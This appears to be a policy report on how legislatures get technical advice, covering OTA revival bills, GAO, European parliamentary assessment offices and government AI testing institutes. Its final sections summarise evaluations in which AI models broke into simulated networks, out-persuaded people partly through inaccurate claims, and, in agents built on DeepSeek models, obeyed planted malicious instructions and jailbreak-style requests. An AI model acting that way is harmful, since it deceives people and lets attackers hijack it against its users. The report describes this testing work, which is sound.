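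Under the main provisions described in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would also report on scientific and technical trends of national importance, and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year.

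The bill does not specify funding. Takano (2024) made the most recent request in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)*, asking a House subcommittee for $6 million for the old office. That is about 18% of OTA's last full budget in 2019 dollars. A full OTA report cost an average of $500,000 in the mid-1980s. Even without adjusting that figure for inflation, $6 million would pay for 12 reports and leave nothing for quick answers.

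Both chambers must also pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Takano and his allies tried to correct OTA's weaknesses in an earlier version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). It would have let any member request an assessment, subject to review by the board. The office could have shared preliminary findings during a study. Staff could also have given briefings and helped draft bills without going to the board, if they relied on existing research and expertise.

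These changes would have made the office faster and opened it to many more members, but they carried some risk. In 1984, critics of OTA's missile defence paper complained that the office had released it without the board's approval. A hurried answer to one member about a contested AI bill could draw similar complaints, especially if the member quoted it in debate as the office's official view.

The 2023 bill would also have required the office to carry out equal numbers of assessments for members of each party, as far as practicable. This might have reassured Republicans who remembered OTA's ties to Edward Kennedy. But if Democrats sent in 40 good requests and Republicans sent in ten, strict equality would have limited the office to 20 studies, ten for each party, even if it had the staff to do all 50.

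### Would it have more power to test models or demand information?

The 2023 bill kept both of the main legal limits on OTA. The office still could not have run its own test facilities, and it could have compelled a company to hand over records only by a majority vote of its board. Neither Will nor the Federation of American Scientists, which supports H.R. 10946, mentions a change to either limit in the new bill. Without such a change, the office would have no clear right to examine a model that a developer uses only internally.

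GAO is not much better placed. It has a legal right to see federal agencies' records but no general right to see private companies' records. The ban on OTA test facilities doesn't apply to GAO, which has covertly tested some AI platforms. This testing works only on products GAO can access as a customer.

Congress could get some of the missing information through the executive branch. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, may hold results that companies have not published. The Tech CONNECT draft would require agencies to give the new adviser information on request, as the 1972 act does for OTA, unless a law prohibited disclosure. Laws that protect trade secrets could be a large exception, so sponsors who want an office to see CAISSI's results would do well to write that access into the bill.

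Congressional committees can also subpoena companies and pass the documents to whichever advisers they trust, but they first need to know what to ask for. An expert who has run evaluations could tell a committee to request every run of a test, including the abandoned ones, and the prompts and tools used to produce each score. Such advice is probably the most useful thing any of these offices could do about company secrecy without new powers.

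### Comparing the options

The R Street Institute's *Testimony concerning prospects for increasing scientific and technical expertise in Congress* reported broad interest in better advice but no consensus on whether to revive OTA, expand the existing agencies or create something new. Congress still has much the same choices seven years after the 2019 study.

| | Fund OTA under the 1972 act | Pass H.R. 10946 | Enlarge GAO's role | Leave things as they are |
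|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 18 months for a full report, after a new board and staff are in place | Two weeks for questions, longer for full studies | Existing staff can start at once; more staff could do more studies at the same time | Days or weeks from the Congressional Research Service; longer for a GAO assessment |
| Independence | Board split evenly between the parties | Both parties share control | One head with a 15-year term | Same as for GAO today |
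| Access to company data | Board can subpoena records | No new powers announced | No general right to companies' records | No general right to companies' records |
| Political durability | Congress has left the act in place since 1995 but provided no money | Needs a new law and then money every year | Legal basis for ten years under the Tech FUTURES draft | STAA has no law of its own |

Reopening OTA under the old act would be legally simple, but it would also restore the narrow rule on who can request a study. Bringing back the office without changing that rule would make little sense.

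GAO could improve its service soonest, because it already has analysts, office space and a record of completed studies. With more money, it could start several AI assessments in 2027, including one on the proposals to regulate frontier models. A new office would first have to hire a director and staff, and win members' trust. The Federation of American Scientists notes that OTA took most of a decade to do that.

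But GAO's independence is less secure than its head's long tenure suggests. *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a congressional commission spent more than a year on its search the last time the post came open. In November 2026, after the midterm elections, members got 24 hours to find candidates, and top Democrats called the process a "sham". If the next head takes office this way, Democrats may distrust GAO's technology assessments too, however good they are. The agriculture secretary had also recently challenged GAO's findings about her department's reorganisation, calling them a partisan attack. GAO's audits will always make it some enemies, and STAA will share them as long as it is part of GAO.

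STAA is especially vulnerable because it lacks a stable basis in law, as the commission's fact sheet on the Tech FUTURES draft notes. A new head of GAO could shrink it or move its analysts to other work, and Congress would have to notice and object to stop this. The draft would make such changes harder. It would also require GAO to list STAA separately in its budget requests, which would let supporters see whether GAO was neglecting it but also give budget-cutters an easier target.

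The history of OTA suggests that a legal basis offers only limited protection, since the act that created the office is still law 31 years after it closed. Money and regular users matter more, and a small new agency starts without either.

Congress could also both enlarge GAO's role and open a new office. This would cost $19.4 million a year, with $13.4 million for GAO and $6 million for the new office. That is less than the $21.3 million Congress gave OTA in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. GAO could do the long studies, while the new office answered urgent questions and kept both parties involved. If Congress will pay for only one, strengthening GAO is the safer choice for the next year or two, provided that lawmakers also give STAA a legal basis and ask it to study the decisions before them.

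### Would a new office duplicate existing work?

Opponents of OTA argued in 1995 that it duplicated other agencies' work, and that argument would be stronger today. In 1995 GAO had no technology assessment programme. By 2026 it had a dedicated office and had just published a study of AI and cybersecurity, with policy options much like OTA's. The Congressional Research Service already answers many questions from members within two weeks.

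Supporters reply that the existing agencies have different jobs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, GAO mainly evaluates ongoing programmes and the Congressional Research Service has to cover every subject before Congress, while the new office would offer both quick answers and long studies on technology. This describes the Congressional Research Service fairly but understates what GAO now does through STAA. The coordination that H.R. 10946 would require could stop two teams from starting the same study, but it isn't evidence that Congress needs both teams.

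The better argument for a new office is that the same analysts would give quick answers and write long studies. Suppose a member reads that two AI models have broken into a hardened test network, and wants to know whether hospitals in her district are in danger. Within a day or two, an analyst who has spent months on AI and cybersecurity could explain that the test had no active defenders and that the models' safeguards were off. The analyst could also tell her which hospital systems were most at risk and what the law already required of them. GAO's cybersecurity team could do this too, if GAO gave it the time and members knew to call.

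Experts on leave might give the new office another advantage. Someone who had recently run evaluations at a university or an AI company would know things a career analyst could only read about. But a one-year limit is shorter than a typical OTA assessment, so some experts would leave before their studies were finished. An employee of a developer could also spend a year advising Congress on how to regulate that developer and then return. The 2023 bill left the rules for such appointments to the board. For AI, the board would at least need to keep these experts out of decisions that affect their employers.

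### Would members use it?

Sceptics can also point out that Congress has rejected every attempt in three decades to bring OTA back. Most members seem to manage without it, and those who say they want better advice have not been willing to pay for it. If OTA closed because too few members used it, a smaller successor could fail for the same reason.

Supporters answer that the old rules suppressed demand, since most members couldn't ask for a full assessment. They also expect AI to increase demand. The Federation of American Scientists wants the new office to build a wide group of users from the start, and hopes members will bring their questions before they commit to a position.

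Opening the office to every member could instead overload it. If each of the 535 voting members sent in one question a year, the office would receive about ten a week and, with a two-week deadline, would have about 20 open at any time. The staff that $6 million could pay for might manage that, but they would have little time left for the long studies that are supposed to make the office's quick answers reliable. The office would need the right to refuse some questions or pass them to the Congressional Research Service.

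Nobody can know in advance whether members would use a new office. A failed bill is weak evidence that they wouldn't, because many people use services they would not have voted to create. Supporters' predictions that members would use it are equally untested. The 2023 bill would have required the board to report to the appropriations subcommittees every year on how many requests the office received and what it did with them. If a new law had the same rule, the members who control the office's funding could see within two or three years whether their colleagues were using it.

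## How do other parliaments assess technology?

Several European parliaments have offices that assess technology for their members, as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did for Congress, usually with far fewer staff. These offices study how AI affects people and what a legislature could do about it. They rely mainly on published research and outside experts, so they can do little to check what developers do not disclose.

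Many other parliaments belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). EPTA's *Full Members* lists 14 full members and ten associates. According to EPTA's *Organisational rules*, some parliaments give the work to a permanent committee of members, some to a unit within their own administration, and some to an independent institution with a standing mandate to advise parliament. The choice affects who picks the questions and who can block unwelcome findings.

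### Britain: short briefings from inside Parliament

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has served both houses of the UK Parliament since 1989. It has 13 permanent staff and can produce about 30 major briefings a year. In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, Bennett (2026), who heads the office, describes how it produces these briefings.

Members of either house, POST's staff and its board can propose subjects. The staff check that no other research team in Parliament is already doing the work, then favour proposals for work that would help members and be ready in time for an expected debate or bill. The board, which includes members of both houses and outside experts, discusses the shortlist. But POST's *Editorial policy* makes the office's authors and its head responsible for choosing subjects and deciding what goes into each briefing.

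A doctoral student on a 13-week fellowship usually does much of the research and drafting for a briefing, supervised by a permanent member of staff. The fellow reads the main literature, interviews up to 15 people and finishes a first draft by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues check it for impartiality. Outside reviewers, including academics, interest groups and the government department concerned, then have ten working days to comment. The briefing is limited to 3,600 words plus a summary, and makes no recommendations. Anyone can read and reuse it.

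A POST briefing typically takes three to six months, compared with about 18 months for a full OTA assessment. Briefings are also cheap for Parliament, because outside research bodies pay the 30 or so fellows who come each year. Bennett considers it an advantage that POST can cover any subject without employing specialists in it. This approach works well when academics have already studied the question. But much of the best evidence on frontier models is inside companies, and a fellow with 13 weeks and no right to see company records will mostly learn what the companies choose to publish.

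### France: members do the studies themselves

France's Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) is a committee of 18 deputies and 18 senators that advises both chambers. Its members lead the studies, hold hearings with experts and present the results. TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France* reports that three OPECST members discussed recent studies with the directors of EPTA's member offices at the May 2025 meeting.

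A legislator who has spent months on a study can explain it in debate without help and propose an amendment based on it. But her opponents may treat the study as one more politician's opinion, especially if the subject already divides the parties. The European Parliament has a similar panel of members, called STOA, which commissions most of its studies from outside researchers.

### Germany: a research institute under contract

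Members of the German Bundestag first proposed an assessment office in April 1973, six months after Congress created OTA, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*. The Bundestag didn't set one up until 1990, partly because the parties disagreed about what form it should take. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to hire an outside institution, the Social Democrats wanted an internal unit with about 15 staff, and the Greens wanted a foundation.

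The Bundestag chose an outside institution to assess technology for it. A research centre in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) ever since. In its official handbook, the Bundestag (2025) says it wanted to draw on existing expertise, keep the administration flexible and reduce the risk of party interference.

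KIT has to compete for the contract every five years, and the current one runs until August 2028. KIT's *Technology Assessment* (2023) put TAB's annual budget at about €2.6 million, including payments to partners and outside experts, and its research team at ten people. The $6 million that Representative Takano requested for reopening OTA is about twice that budget. In 2024 and 2025 together, TAB completed eight full assessments and six shorter studies, and wrote 18 profiles of emerging technologies, each about ten pages long. It publishes its reports and provides four-page summaries of the full assessments in German and English.

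Researchers outside parliament do the work, but the parties control the choice of subjects and the acceptance of finished reports. Each parliamentary group has one member on a panel that meets monthly. According to TAB (2026), the panel prepares these and all other decisions by consensus. This gives each party a reason to trust the results, but it also gives each one a veto. OTA's evenly divided board could act with the support of a single member from the other side, whereas TAB needs the agreement of every group in the Bundestag.

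### The Netherlands: an institute that also speaks to the public

The Dutch education and science minister set up what is now the Rathenau Institute in 1986, on the advice of a commission led by the physicist Gerhart Rathenau. It is part of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and it tries to inform public debate as well as parliament. One of its newest projects in EPTA's list addresses the question "Does convenience serve people?" A committee finishing a bill would probably not request such a study, though its members might benefit from one before they started drafting. An institute that chooses its own questions can raise a problem early, but parliament may have no use for the findings.

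| | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (UK) | Its head and authors, after consulting members | Permanent staff and visiting doctoral students | Little time to go beyond published evidence |
| OPECST (France) | Members of parliament | Members, with staff support | Opponents may see the results as political |
| TAB (Germany) | A committee, with consensus among the parties | A research institute under contract | One party can block a subject or a report |
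| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | The institute | Its own researchers | Parliament may not need the answers |

### The German study of deepfakes

In 2022, TAB began a short study of deepfakes, which are sounds, images or videos that seem authentic but were made or altered with AI. The Bundestag's digital affairs committee had requested the study, and the committee in charge of TAB wanted an overview of the technology, its uses and, above all, the law.

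The Bundestag's *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026) took about three years to produce, although its format was supposed to be quick. The researchers reviewed the literature and commissioned a legal opinion from two professors. According to the study, they received the opinion in June 2023 but did not use it until 2024 because of staff changes. By then it was becoming outdated, so at the end of 2024 they paid another legal scholar to comment on their draft. They updated the text again in August 2025. The committee accepted the report on 17 December 2025, and the Bundestag published it six weeks later.

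TAB's English summary *Deepfakes* explains that German law had no rule specifically about deepfakes. Victims could rely on image rights, copyright, data protection and several criminal offences, but these left gaps, particularly for sexualised deepfakes of adults. Even where a law applied, the people responsible were often abroad, and victims said the authorities were reluctant to prosecute. The study also found that forgers can use detection software to improve their fakes. Nobody had reliable figures on how widely people used deepfake technology.

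TAB suggested closing the legal gaps, developing ways to prove that recordings are genuine, and teaching people to be more careful about what they see. It also advised the Bundestag to weigh any new rules carefully, since deepfakes have legitimate uses in satire, film and education, and a broad ban could restrict public debate.

It is hard to say what the study changed. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had already sent the Bundestag a bill against deepfakes in August 2025 (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes*, 2025). In early 2026 the federal justice ministry drafted its own law. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Classification of the current draft bill on the regulation of deepfakes* (2026) presents the ministry's draft as a response to a debate greatly accelerated by manipulated recordings of celebrities.

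The study may still have influenced the details. The research centre is at the University of Würzburg, where the scholar who commented on TAB's draft also worked, so lawyers could have passed ideas to one another without citing the study. But crediting TAB with any part of the law would require showing that the ministry would otherwise have written it differently.

### Studies of AI and work

POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) examined how British workplaces use AI and how it affects job opportunities and working conditions. Five months later, institutes in Vienna and Karlsruhe wrote a narrower, six-page paper for the Austrian Parliament on whether workers lose skills when they use AI and how it affects people starting their careers. That paper, ÖAW-ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), identified risks such as deskilling, especially in skilled service work, but warned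 that labour market forecasts are methodologically uncertain.

TAB studied whether public employers should analyse data about their staff to plan recruitment and training. It concluded that this could help, but that employers should use transparent criteria, involve staff councils early and set strict ethical limits on how they use the data.

Parliamentary offices are well suited to studying AI and work, because their analysts can learn a good deal from employers, unions and official statistics without access to an unreleased model.

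These offices are much less useful for judging what the newest models can do, partly because they don't test those models themselves. In Britain the AI Security Institute does that, and it serves the executive. Their studies can also take too long. In June 2026 the Bundestag's research committee approved 12 new studies from about 50 proposals, including one on the potential and risks of AI agents. TAB will carry them out in turn until the end of 2027, and developers will probably have replaced today's agents several times by then. The study of agents could still be valuable if it concentrates on lasting questions, such as who is liable when an agent makes a bad purchase.

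POST can respond sooner than GAO. It published *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience* (2026) in June, five months before GAO released its much longer assessment of AI and cybersecurity. A legislature could use both formats, with a short briefing for members who must vote soon and a longer study for those who will have to revise the law later.

### Asking citizens to assess a technology

In a participatory assessment, members of the public study the evidence and reach their own conclusions. The Danish Board of Technology popularized one form, the consensus conference, in the late 1980s and 1990s. In December 1995, TAB asked in its newsletter whether such conferences were "a new element of democratic technology policy".

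A consensus conference usually has a panel of about 15 lay people, whom the organisers choose for their varied backgrounds. The panel spends two weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask. Its members then question experts, often including some who disagree with one another, in public for a day or more. They withdraw to write a report, which they present to politicians and the press. The experts may correct factual mistakes but cannot change the panel's conclusions.

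Belgium's government held a larger citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while the country chaired the Council of the European Union. Over three weekends, 60 people chosen by lot learned about AI from experts, discussed their hopes and fears in groups, and wrote down what they wanted from European policy. The panel came too late to affect the main provisions of the EU's AI Act, which negotiators had agreed in December 2023. At most, it could influence how governments applied the Act or what they did next.

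The best reason to hold such panels is that assessments always involve value judgements, as Richard Sclove argued about OTA. Suppose an AI system would let a hospital see patients sooner but also monitor its nurses constantly. An expert can estimate both effects but has no special authority to say how much privacy a shorter wait is worth. A panel can discuss this trade-off openly and give its reasons.

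A panel of 15, or even 60, is too small to represent a country's opinions precisely, and people who give up several weekends may be unusually interested in politics. The organisers also influence the panel a lot by choosing the first speakers and writing the background material. If they invited mostly AI developers, the citizens would depend on the same companies as the legislators. Panels are therefore better at revealing which trade-offs people care about than at settling technical disputes.

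Politicians can also ignore the panel's report. To make that harder, a parliament could promise in advance to debate it and answer each recommendation. It would also have to hold the panel before drafting the law.

### Do these offices influence policy?

Members of parliament use the offices' work. Bennett reports that 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings cited POST's research from January to July 2025. The count misses much of this use, because a debate counts once even if several speakers cite POST, as three did in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Members may also use a briefing without mentioning it, or raise it in a private meeting.

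Citations can make an office look more influential than it is. Bennett summarises a 2023 review of research on legislatures, by Mathieu Ouimet and colleagues, which found that legislators use evidence mainly to make a decision, to understand an issue, or to gain a political or strategic advantage. A citation rarely shows which purpose the evidence served. Bennett writes that committees mainly use facts from POST's briefings to support their conclusions, and sometimes quote POST to strengthen their case to the government. Some of those committees may have reached their conclusions before reading the briefings.

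The review also found that legislators are more likely to use evidence from someone they know and trust. It identified non-partisan research capacity inside legislatures as a promising way to increase the use of evidence. These findings are a good argument for having such an office, but they don't show that any particular office has improved a law.

TAB's figures have similar limits. TAB reports that in 2023 it presented results to committees six times, the Bundestag debated its reports twice in plenary, and parliamentary papers mentioned it 12 times. The Bundestag's handbook gives better evidence that the reports reach members beyond the committee in charge of TAB. From 2010 to 2016, other committees took the lead in considering 16 of the 24 reports the handbook counts. Outside parliament, the 25 most popular publications account for about half of all downloads and page views each year,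 with AI and digital technology the leading subjects. But TAB acknowledges that such data can't show how closely anyone read the publications.

Comparing subjects that an office studied with subjects it didn't would not solve the problem. POST chooses subjects because Parliament is about to discuss them. Those subjects would produce more debates and amendments than the rest even if nobody read the briefings.

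A parliament could run an experiment to get better evidence of whether assessments help. If POST had ten equally good proposals for assessments and time for five, it could choose five at random and then compare how committees handled all ten topics. Researchers could look at whether members asked more precise questions or caught more errors in ministers' answers. They would still need many years of data to detect an effect on legislation, because parliaments pass few laws on any one technology and each law has many causes. They could also miss an assessment's greatest benefit, which may be persuading a minister to drop a bad policy before anyone else has seen it.

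### Argentina's committee hearings on AI

Chile, Japan and South Korea have associate members in EPTA, but parliaments also assess AI through their ordinary committees. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of parliaments, reports for example that the science committee of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies held several round tables on AI between August and October 2024. Committee members, entrepreneurs, researchers and public officials discussed how the technology was developing and how existing laws might have to change.

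Members also proposed a resolution asking the security ministry to report on the structure, purpose and tools of a new unit that would use AI in security work. Legislators are well placed to ask for this information because a minister has more reason to answer parliament than to answer a visiting researcher.

Round tables are quick and cheap, but they leave legislators dependent on experts with a stake in the outcome, as Senator Bartlett complained in 1963. An assessment office could prepare the questions and check the answers.

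### The Flemish and Danish closures

The Flemish Parliament in Belgium had its own technology assessment institute from 2000 until the end of 2012, when it abolished the institute and moved the work and several employees to a technological research institute. The Danish Board of Technology lost its public funding at about the same time, even though organisers in other countries had copied its consensus conferences. The Board continued as a non-profit foundation, and Denmark is now an associate member of EPTA rather than a full one.

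The two organisations were designed differently, and each resembled offices that survived. The Flemish institute was attached to its parliament, as POST and TAB are. The Danish board worked with the public as well as with politicians, as the Rathenau Institute does. So neither close ties to parliament nor a public following was enough to protect an office. All of them, including OTA, have depended on politicians who could stop funding them.

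Some arrangements make closure more awkward. The Bundestag would have to end a contract early to close TAB before August 2028, and every party helps choose its studies. POST is a small team within the House of Commons research service, so it may attract less attention from people looking for cuts than a separate agency would. Neither office has faced a determined attempt at closure like the one Congress made in 1995.

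In both Flanders and Denmark, some of the expertise remained after the public body closed. But a foundation that depends on project grants has to study what its funders will pay for. Danish legislators who want an independent assessment of an AI bill can still ask the foundation for help, but someone has to fund the work first.

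## How do government institutes test AI systems themselves?

Since 2023, several governments have created institutes that run their own tests of AI models. These institutes can sometimes examine a model before its release, which parliamentary assessment offices cannot do. They have confirmed some developers' warnings about their products and measured effects that developers had not reported. In Britain and the United States, however, they can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

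### From a proposal to working institutes

Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, made an early case for this work in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They thought governments were too slow because officials gathered experts only when a problem came up. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would fund measurement schemes that served their own interests, and officials surprised by new products would rush to make laws.

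In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark, who could cite this work as a precedent, wanted governments to set the aims of such projects and keep the central data and tools, while hiring universities or companies for some of the work. Officials who did the testing would also gain skills that other departments could use.

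Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments track new research through published papers, benchmarks and open-source data. For testing, they expected officials to use only systems that any customer could buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' information. Testing these systems would have been enough to detect biased facial recognition, but not to examine a model with dangerous hacking skills before criminals could use it.

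Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), studies severe risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. AISI says it did research on more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years.

Both institutes have changed their names and some of their aims. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),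 according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The American centre calls itself industry's "primary point of contact within the US government" for AI testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). At that point, no law had established the centre. The House science committee later unanimously approved a measure that would do so and rename it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

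The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The office both tests models and enforces the AI Act, so it can demand access that the British and American institutes have to negotiate. It has invited outside organisations to bid for contracts to develop many of its tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes in 2024. In the first joint exercise, institutes from three countries tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A government that relies on another country's findings therefore needs to know exactly how the testers got them. The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025 and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

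### An evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy test, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. That test and the institute's earlier hacking tests show how an evaluation works in practice.

Testers begin with a harm they want to prevent and work out what an AI system would have to do to cause it. For Zero Energy, AISI imagined an intruder on the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. This step depends heavily on judgement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI development, describes the study of such threats as "nascent" and says that benchmarks (standardised tests) often miss important abilities. An institute could precisely measure a system's ability to cause a disaster in one way while overlooking an easier way.

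Next, the institute needs the right version of the model. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so refusals didn't hide what the model could do. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November.

The testers then build tasks that stand in for the threat. AISI first adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players exploit a security flaw to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, so the institute began building cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, has a planted attack route of 32 steps. Because the testers know every step, they can score an attempt that fails partway. Another, Zero Energy,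 is closer to a real target because it has no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

A model's first try may be far below its best, so testers give it tools, plenty of computing power and several attempts. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April 2026, it let models use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and recorded how far each model got as it used more tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompts.

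Testers also need something to compare a score with. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this to suggest that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

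Legislators may find comparisons with people easier to interpret. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a problem that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. Digital Today reported that AISI estimated a human expert might need about 12 hours, or about 70 times as long, but this is only one problem. Some news coverage of Zero Energy also compared the models' five-hour break-in with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

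Finally, the institute has to report how certain it is. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which leaves much less doubt, but a model with a true success rate of only 78% would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.78 to the twelfth power).

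Officials should be cautious about small differences between models. On AISI's hardest set of shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Officials also shouldn't be too reassured by a low success rate, because a real attacker may be able to keep trying. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

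### What Zero Energy added to OpenAI's own account

Under its safety rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also gets this rating if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. While GPT-6.2 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. In the system card for Astra, which came out on 17 November, OpenAI stated that the model had reached the Critical level.

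The public also had results from Irregular, a private company that tests AI systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

AISI's test added evidence from a network that OpenAI had not designed, and figures that officials can use, but it didn't reveal a danger that OpenAI had hidden. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, but its median break-in took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI also reported that both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

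An independent check guards against exaggeration as well as concealment. A company that rates its own model as dangerously capable is also advertising it, so without one a government might not know whether to believe the rating.

AISI concluded that its results supported the rating. The results bear mainly on the second ability, attacking a hardened target when given a broad goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the test aimed to find out whether models could discover and exploit a route through the network by themselves. But the setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, yet they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can get into one from outside.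 AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Automated security controls were running, but nobody was responding to them, so the test can't show whether a security team would have caught the models. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

### Testing persuasion on people

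Testers need human subjects to measure persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The researchers compared each group's change in opinion with the control group's.

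The AI systems beat every group of human experts, although the researchers had tried to give the experts a good chance of winning. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

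| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at key points in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over them disappeared.

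The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with about 12 when it had to write like a person. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

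Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which is more attention than most campaigns could expect from a voter.

Developers had told the public much less about persuasion. Strauss and colleagues found that it was among the high-stakes topics that corporate papers rarely covered, and in 2025 OpenAI dropped it from the severe risks that its safety framework tracks. A developer also has little reason to hire champion debaters to compete against its rivals' models as well as its own. Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models from four companies, all publicly available, so they needed no special access. This was close to what Whittlestone and Clark had proposed in 2021.

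### CAISSI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISSI, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model outperformed the DeepSeek models on almost all the benchmarks.

CAISI also tested security by checking whether AI agents would obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to obey as those built on the American frontier models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

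DeepSeek's own announcements had focused on how well its models reason, write code and solve mathematical problems. A ministry considering one of these models because it was cheap would have learned from CAISI that an agent built on it could be much easier to hijack. CAISI could test the models without DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download them.

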